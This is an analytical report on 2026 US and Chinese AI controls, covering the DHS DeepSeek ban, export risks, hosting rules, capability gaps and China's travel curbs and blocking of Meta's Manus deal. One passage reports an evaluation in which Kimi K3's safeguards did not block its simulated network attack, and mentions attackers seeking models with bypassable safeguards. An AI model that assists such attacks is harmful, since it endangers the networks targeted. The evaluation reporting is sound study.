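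Most of DHS's reasons for the order concern DeepSeek's own service. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) lists servers in China, the personal data DeepSeek collects when people open accounts, and the chance that Chinese authorities could obtain what federal employees type. The order also covers an American company's tool that runs DeepSeek's weights in Virginia, though none of these reasons applies to it. DHS also argued that the models themselves may contain malware or other vulnerabilities, but it cited research on DeepSeek's iPhone app, which is a separate program from the weights.

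The broad ban is still defensible as a precaution. An agency would struggle to check where every supplier runs its models, and it cannot rule out hidden behaviour by inspecting the weights. A single rule for all DeepSeek products is easier to enforce, but agencies lose tools that may be harmless. As written, the order would even require CAISI, which is part of a civilian department, to get an exception before putting DeepSeek's next model on its own servers for testing.

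Separate orders cover defence and intelligence systems. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) notes that the orders give no reasons and that the civilian order is broader because it covers products built with DeepSeek.

### Compliance risks for companies

The DHS order also binds many federal contractors. Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) explains that those with certain contract clauses must make a reasonable inquiry into whether they or their subcontractors supplied DeepSeek products or used them in doing the work. They have three business days to report anything they find. A contractor that maintains a benefits website may have to ask which coding assistant a subcontractor's programmers used, even if the finished website contains no AI.

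Export law creates a different risk, which does depend on hosting. If an engineer at an aerospace supplier in Ohio pastes an unpublished, export-controlled design into DeepSeek's API for translation, she sends technology to China, which is an export and probably an unlicensed one. If she uses the same weights on her employer's server in Ohio, she exports nothing. If the weights run on a cloud server in Ireland, sending the design there is still an export, but to Ireland rather than China. The EAR's exemption for encrypted data is a poor fit because the model has to process the prompt unencrypted.

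The risk is greater when the developer is on the Entity List, as Zhipu has been since January 2025. Downloading Zhipu's GLM-5.2 sends the company nothing, so it is generally allowed. But sending Zhipu unpublished source code could require a licence, even if sending the same code to other Chinese recipients would not. A programmer might send such code without thinking about it, by including it in a request to Zhipu's API or attaching it to a bug report.

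Companies may not know which model they are using. Just Security reports that the coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have integrated Zhipu models, and warns that Chinese systems may be processing large amounts of proprietary American code. Whether any of that code leaves the country depends on where the platform runs the model, so customers need to know the hosting location as well as the developer. Hosting also matters for European businesses, because sending customers' personal data to an API in China could breach the GDPR rule that Kamp applied to DeepSeek.

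### American hosts and the August 2026 decision

While regulators were acting against DeepSeek's app, American cloud companies were offering the company's model weights to customers. Microsoft announced that it would host DeepSeek-R1 and claimed to have tested it. Just Security calls this the only such public claim by a major provider about a Chinese model. But Microsoft now tells customers that models it does not sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft". A business that chooses an American host to avoid sending data to China may therefore be using a model that the host has not tested.

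Developers can use licences to keep some control over who hosts their models. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, released in July 2026, requires companies that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if their revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months. A large American cloud company would have to negotiate with Moonshot before offering K3, even though anyone can download the weights.

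The US government has considered several ways to restrict the hosting of Chinese models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that in 2025 the administration discussed an executive order that would have let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials also considered using the Entity List and supply-chain rules. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October the government had not put open-weight developers on the Entity List over distillation.

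An article in Just Security favours using a Commerce Department programme that can prohibit foreign technology services. The department could name particular developers, as it did with the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky in 2024, or define a whole category, as it did with Chinese connected cars in 2025. Either approach could stop American companies from hosting Chinese models, but the article acknowledges that neither could recall weights people have already downloaded.

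The federal review scheme for frontier models will not do much to limit Chinese models either. Officials told developers at a White House meeting on 4 August 2026 that open-weight models would be exempt, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The exemption applies to both American and Chinese models. Axios reports that the unpublished framework states that nothing in it restricts open models once released. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, told Axios that a voluntary scheme "was never going to be the right tool" for models such as Kimi K3.

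He is probably right, since Moonshot has little reason to submit its models to the US government, and CAISI can test the weights once they are public. But a review is most useful before publication. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had wanted mandatory reviews for both open and closed models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, told Axios that the exemption could help Chinese open-source companies.

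The House committees' report of 20 November proposes much wider bans. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the two Republican chairmen want to keep all Chinese-developed models out of federal systems and contract work and out of sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and to stop organisations from spending federal cybersecurity grants on these models. These recommendations had no legal force as of the end of November.

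### How far Chinese models are behind

The most detailed public comparisons come from CAISI. It scores models with a method from educational testing, which treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. The chance that a model succeeds depends on the difference between its ability, θ, and the task's difficulty, δ:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then converts ability to a points scale on which a 400-point advantage means ten times the odds of solving a task. CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

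CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's results suggested a gap of only two months. CAISI's estimate is more credible because it used some unpublished tests, which developers cannot train on, and CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results. CAISI is part of a government with an interest in an American lead, but it reproduced one of DeepSeek's reported scores.

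The next two models were closer to American ones. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June, similar overall to an American model from six months earlier and similar in cyber ability to one from four months earlier. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The results UK AISI describes are for cyber tasks, though NDTV presents the gap as general.

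The gap between Chinese and American models depends heavily on the task. Kimi K3 prompted claims that it had nearly closed, including the suggestion in Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) that the American lead may have collapsed. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that K3 came first in a human-preference ranking of website code, but scored about 39 per cent on a set of very hard mathematics problems where some American models scored close to 90.

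Cyberattack ability matters most for judging the June order. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests in which models tried to exploit 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. But K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not block its attempts.

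### Whether restrictions on American models send users to Chinese ones

Critics of the June order argued that cutting off American models pushes customers towards Chinese ones. Tech Times' *AI Export Controls Fail Their First Real Test* (2026) emphasized that GLM-5.2 appeared a day after the order, in a form that no export control could reach. The timing was a coincidence, since such a model takes far longer than a day to train. CAISI's results undercut the claim that GLM-5.2 was a ready substitute. It scored below Claude Opus 4.8 on both of CAISI's cyber benchmarks, and Opus 4.8 stayed available throughout, so an ordinary Fable 5 user had a better American alternative.

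Attackers, by contrast, may want a model that nobody can monitor or switch off and whose safeguards they can bypass. According to the summer's figures, withholding a top American model denied attackers abilities that no downloadable model yet had. If Chinese developers stay four to eight months behind, the benefit of withholding it is temporary.

Many businesses had adopted Chinese models before the order. National Law Review reports that these models accounted for about 61 per cent of the text processed in mid-2026 through OpenRouter, an American service that directs requests to different models, and that Alibaba's Qwen models had passed a billion downloads. According to Uren, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, handled 60 per cent of the tokens that American users requested through OpenRouter in August. That puts the Chinese share of those tokens between 30 and 60 per cent.

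Neither OpenRouter figure represents the whole market. OpenRouter's data leave out companies that run models on their own machines, which makes Chinese models' share look smaller than it is, and companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, which makes it look larger. Downloads measure use even less accurately, because one company may download a model many times and never use it.

Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes Cursor, were among the companies the House committees questioned, and they said they choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. Airbnb launched its Qwen-based customer service agent in 2025, and Anysphere released a coding model based on Kimi in March 2026, according to Jones (2026), in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. Both decisions came before the June order, so the order cannot explain them.

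Price is a large part of Chinese models' appeal, though the usual per-token comparison exaggerates the savings. The committees reported that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token, but models differ in ability and in how many tokens they need for a job. When CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, completing tasks with V4 Pro cost between 53 per cent less and 41 per cent more.

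Political pressure can also push companies away from Chinese models. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing them out because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Cursor can drop them more easily than most companies because its owner, SpaceX, develops the Grok models. A Chinese analyst quoted in *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*, from the state newspaper Global Times, argued that Washington can keep Chinese models out of its own agencies but cannot stop their wider adoption.

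The substitution argument is stronger for foreign governments that worry about the next order. French President Emmanuel Macron warned at the G7 summit in June that American companies would suffer if Washington could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next. A country that has downloaded a model does not face that danger. Singapore's national model and one from the United Arab Emirates are both built on Qwen, though their developers chose it before the June order. More than a third of national projects that start from an open model use an American one, according to National Law Review.

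A downloaded American model is as hard to switch off as a Chinese one, so a government worried about losing access does not need a Chinese model. It may still choose one if the American models it can download are worse or cost more to run. The House committees therefore recommend a national programme for American open-weight models, with public computing power and lawful access to frontier models for training. Uren thinks this would do more good than trying to obstruct Chinese models.

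## China's controls on its AI staff, companies and foreign services

China's controls mostly try to stop researchers, founders and companies from taking technology abroad, and they keep unregistered foreign AI services away from the Chinese public. American controls, by contrast, mostly keep foreign people and companies away from American models and chips. Some of the Chinese controls are in published law. Others are known only from journalists' unnamed sources, and the Chinese government has not confirmed them.

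### Permission to travel

For years, Beijing has restricted foreign travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state-owned companies, which often hold their senior executives' passports. It rarely restricted travel by staff at private companies. In 2025, however, The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports, and the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, though they had not banned such trips.

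The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg story from May 2026, reports that some founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval before any trip abroad. Officials choose them for their importance to the country, regardless of rank or employer. Previously, some engineers had to report their travel plans but did not always need permission. Bloomberg's sources did not know how many people now need approval.

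In September, Bloomberg reported that officials had extended the requirement to some families. According to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives need approval even for short trips. A founder whose children are in Beijing has a strong reason to come back, and officials may have extended the requirement for that reason.

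The published rule, State Council Order 841, is narrower. Premier Li Qiang signed it in July, and it took effect on 15 September. Under Article 4, the Commerce Ministry and other central departments may bar Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they have violated export control or technology trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. In Sinocism's translation, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), bans on the article's other grounds last six months to three years, but this one has no stated limit.

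| Measure | Who it affects | Basis for the account |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to avoid the US, 2025 | Leading AI founders and researchers | Press report, unnamed sources |
| Approval for foreign travel, May 2026 | Selected AI staff at private firms | Press report, unnamed sources |
| Approval for relatives, September 2026 | Families of certain AI and chip executives | Press report, unnamed sources |
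| Exit bans, from 15 September 2026 | Citizens who break technology-export and similar rules | Published regulation |

Lawyers disagree about how far Order 841 reaches. Song and Guan (2026) write in *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841* that the order creates no general system of exit approval and that officials cannot stop someone from leaving just because of their job or employer. CISTEC's *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), a note from a Japanese body that advises exporters, treats the order as a clear basis for exit bans whenever national security may be at risk, even if nobody has broken an export rule. The wording of Article 4 favours Song and Guan's reading because it requires a violation. But the 2013 exit and entry law already let central departments stop any citizen whose departure might endanger national security or interests, so officials have the broader power without Article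 4.

Article 6 entitles a person under an exit ban to written notice of the facts, the reasons and how to seek redress. Officials can withhold the notice if it might affect national security, which they could probably claim in most AI cases. The entitlement also applies only to formal bans. If an employer keeps an engineer's passport, or an official tells him by phone that his trip is not approved, he may never receive a decision he could challenge. In *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP that outsiders will learn how widely China uses the rules only once there are actual cases.

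Order 841 and the EAR both use nationality as a test, but they give different results for the Chinese citizen with a green card in California. His green card means that he is not a foreign person under American law, but it doesn't change his nationality under Chinese law. If he visits his parents in Shanghai and officials conclude that he took controlled technology when he left a Chinese employer, they can stop him from leaving China. Song and Guan explain that he would automatically lose his Chinese nationality if he became an American citizen. That would end the risk under Article 4, though China can still stop foreigners from leaving on other grounds, such as being suspects in a criminal case.

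Song and Guan advise technology firms to check, before staff travel, what they will share, and to set written limits on it. They also advise firms to review cases where an employee plans to join a foreign competitor, and to ask whether a conversation, a cloud folder or remote access could transfer controlled technology across the border. American laboratories have to ask much the same questions about deemed exports.

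### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, such as screening job applicants or planning a trip. Engineers at Butterfly Effect, a Beijing company, developed the early version. The founders set up a Singapore company around 2023 and released Manus in March 2025. A few months later, after raising $75 million in a round led by the American investor Benchmark, they moved the headquarters and most of the China-based staff to Singapore. Meta announced on 29 December 2025 that it was buying the business. The companies never disclosed the price, which press estimates put at $2 billion to $3 billion.

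China's Commerce Ministry said in January that it would examine the deal. In March the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, summoned two co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, who lived in Singapore, to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about foreign-investment rules and told them they could not leave China, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China*, a Straits Times article. The Wall Street Journal described this as guidance, not a formal ban, though the difference probably mattered little to the two men. The Commerce Ministry said it was unaware of the matter.

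On 27 April the NDRC announced that a security review had prohibited the purchase and that the parties must undo it. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) calls this the first publicly confirmed use of China's foreign-investment review to unwind a cross-border AI deal. Meta had said the transaction "complied fully with applicable law".

### Why China could block the sale of a Singapore company

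The NDRC gave no reasons. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, an analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer, identifies the law officials applied as the Measures for the Security Review of Foreign Investment, in force since 2021. The Measures let the state prohibit a purchase that affects national security and order the parties to reverse a completed one. In January the Commerce Ministry had also listed rules on export control, technology trade, outbound investment and data transfers, but no agency has published a finding that Meta or Manus broke any of them.

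The review covers foreign investment in China, and this deal appeared to be an American company buying a Singaporean one. But foreign investment under Chinese law includes "indirect" investment, and the decision refers to the Manus project rather than shares in a particular company. Chambers infers that officials saw the product, team and technology as one continuous undertaking that began in China and remained subject to Chinese review after the move. Chinese officials have not confirmed this.

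China may have had a simpler ground, because an affiliate, Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, was still registered there. If Meta gained control of that affiliate along with the Singapore company, it indirectly bought a Chinese business, which the review plainly covers. If not, China's claim depends mainly on where the technology came from and how much of the work was still in China. Manus said in December 2025 that its 105 employees worked in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, but IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* cites a New York Times report that its development teams were in Beijing and Wuhan.

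A test of origin is harder to escape than the ownership tests in American rules. The November 2026 chip rule depends on where a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters, and a company can move its headquarters, as Manus did when it moved to Singapore. The EAR also apply a test of origin to American technology, but American officials publish a list of controlled items. Under the approach Chambers infers, a founder cannot know in advance how much past work in China is too much.

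The companies could not appeal, because security-review decisions are final under Chinese law. Singapore did not defend the company's right to relocate. Its national development minister, Chee Hong Tat, said that nobody had broken local law, but that it was not for Singapore to decide whether a technology company may leave its home country, according to Caixin's *新加坡谈Manus* (2026).

### What happened to Manus

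The deal was undone within about four months of the order. From early June, Meta shut Manus employees out of its internal data systems. Earlier shareholders, including Tencent, bought the company back for $2 billion, and it became independent again on 1 September, according to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026). A person briefed on the decision had told the Financial Times that it was "hard to unwind a done deal" and that the order was more of a warning and a bargaining chip before a Trump–Xi summit, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*.

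Manus deleted data that some users had generated since 29 December 2025, the day Meta announced the purchase. Those users had to back up and restore the data themselves, and some also lost access temporarily.

Manus recovered better than many people expected. TechNode's *Manus parent Butterfly Effect completes more than $500 million funding round* (2026) reports that it raised the money in October. By early December the exit restrictions on Xiao and Ji had ended, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳* (2026). The company kept its Singapore base, which had more than 100 staff, and its business in Japan and San Francisco. It also began hiring in Beijing to build products for the Chinese market, which it had left in 2025. China prevented the sale and regained some of the company's work, but it did not bring the headquarters back.

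### Founders and investors after Manus

Duncan Clark, chair of the consultancy BDA China, told CNBC that founders would now know that "if you start in China, you stay in China" (quoted in IBTimes UK). Other rules have also made it harder to relocate. A State Council regulation on outbound investment took effect on 1 July. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, explain that it replaces a system based mainly on ministries' own rules, and they add in the Chinese version of their note that it expressly covers individuals living in China. A founder who moves shares or assets into a new Singapore company may therefore have to comply with it personally. Regulators have also become stricter with Chinese businesses that list through offshore holding companies, according to Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026), so investors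 in such a company have fewer ways to sell their shares.

Chinese AI companies may also need permission to accept foreign money. Sing Tao Headline's *防AI华企外流︱中国叫停美资收购Manus 两创始人禁离境* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report, again based on unnamed sources, that regulators told Moonshot, StepFun and other private firms not to accept American capital without official approval. Deng's *Despite blocking Meta's Manus deal, China says 'door open' to foreign tech* quotes an NDRC spokesman's reply that the agency had "never required Chinese tech firms not to accept foreign investment". Both statements could be true, because regulators could require firms to seek approval without requiring them to refuse the investment.

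Manus's October funding does not establish whether foreign investors have been deterred. Three of the five investors Lianhe Zaobao names (Tencent, HongShan and ZhenFund) had just bought the company back from Meta, so they had more reason than a newcomer to keep supporting it.

The controls could also encourage people to leave sooner. If China's claim on Manus came from research done in China, founders are safer moving before they build anything than after they have a successful product. Engineers may also go abroad early in their careers, according to Bloomberg, before officials consider them important enough to restrict. Nathan Chen, a 17-year-old researcher who had helped make Moonshot's Kimi models cheaper to run, announced in October that he was leaving for the United States after less than a year at the company. The Korea Times' *Chinese teen AI prodigy Nathan Chen said to be joining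 US start-up* (2026) reports that he was joining Discovery Loop, though neither he nor the start-up had confirmed it. His departure shows that valued researchers can still leave, but he may never have been on the approval list.

Nobody has published figures on how many AI staff have asked to travel, how many of those requests officials have refused, or how many founders have dropped plans to relocate. The Carnegie Endowment's study of Chinese researchers who stayed in the United States is too early to measure the effect of these controls, though it may help explain them.

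### Technology exports, open weights and American models

China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports includes some AI. The entry Chambers discusses covers technologies such as speech recognition, speech synthesis and AI interaction interfaces, but only if they are specifically designed for Chinese or the languages of China's minorities. A general-purpose language model that works in dozens of languages does not obviously fit that entry, and Chambers finds no public evidence that Manus did either.

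This leaves model weights largely outside the published controls. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, three months after the Manus decision, so Beijing was not then preventing leading developers from publishing their best models. A Chinese company can therefore publish a model that Meta can download, but may not be allowed to sell itself to Meta. The January 2025 US rule had a similar gap for published weights. The Chinese position makes more sense if officials care most about keeping the engineers who will build the next model, because a foreign company does not acquire them by downloading the weights.

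There is less evidence of limits on Chinese companies' use of American models. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) cites a September Gizmodo report that the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' prompts to Claude. Anthropic had made the same accusation that month, but the Chinese regulator is presumably less worried about copying than about Chinese users' questions going to an American company. This account is second-hand, and the outcome of any investigation is unknown.

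### Registration and blocking of AI services

China's main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration and six other agencies issued in July 2023. They took effect on 15 August and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They do not cover a company that uses a model only for its own research or internal work.

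A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the regulator. This covers most public chatbots. Providers must also keep their models' output in line with "core socialist values" and are responsible for what the models generate.

Article 20 lets the Cyberspace Administration tell other bodies to take "technical measures" against services from abroad that break Chinese rules, which in practice means blocking them. This is a location test like OpenAI's country list, but it is applied by the country receiving the service rather than by the provider.

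A foreign company that wants to offer AI features in China can use a Chinese model instead of its usual one. In most countries, an iPhone can pass a user's question to ChatGPT. For iPhones sold in China, Apple chose Alibaba's AI, according to a February 2025 statement by Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai. This lets Apple keep selling its phones with a model from a company that the Chinese regulator already supervises. The drawback for Apple is that an important feature depends on a supplier that must follow Beijing's content rules.

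### Stated aims on both sides

The Chinese and American governments both say they are protecting national security. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) lists sovereignty, security, development and travellers' rights among the aims of Order 841. On Manus, a Commerce Ministry spokesman said China supports companies' cross-border business as long as they follow Chinese law, according to Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*. American officials justified their measures mainly by citing the risk that China's military and intelligence services would use American models and chips.

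Commercial interests also matter on both sides. The lawyer writing for Chambers describes the Manus decision as partly a way to protect China's AI industry from large American companies that buy promising companies or remove future competitors. That is his interpretation, but "development interests" are an official aim of the exit rules. Anthropic gave competition from Chinese companies as one reason for its ownership rule, and the US government wants the rest of the world to adopt American AI.

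Chambers finds a clearer difference in how the two governments explain their decisions, using TikTok as the comparison. When the United States forced TikTok's Chinese owner to give up control of its American business, Congress published its reasons and the Supreme Court reviewed the law. China blocked the Manus deal without giving reasons or allowing an appeal. The difference is smaller for the June 2026 order against Anthropic, because the Commerce Department published no evidence for it, but an American customer could still challenge that order in court.

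Some researchers now face controls from both the Chinese and US governments. A DeepSeek engineer who wants to join a laboratory in San Francisco may need Beijing's approval to leave China. If he arrives on a work visa, his new employer may need a deemed-export licence before it can show him its source code.
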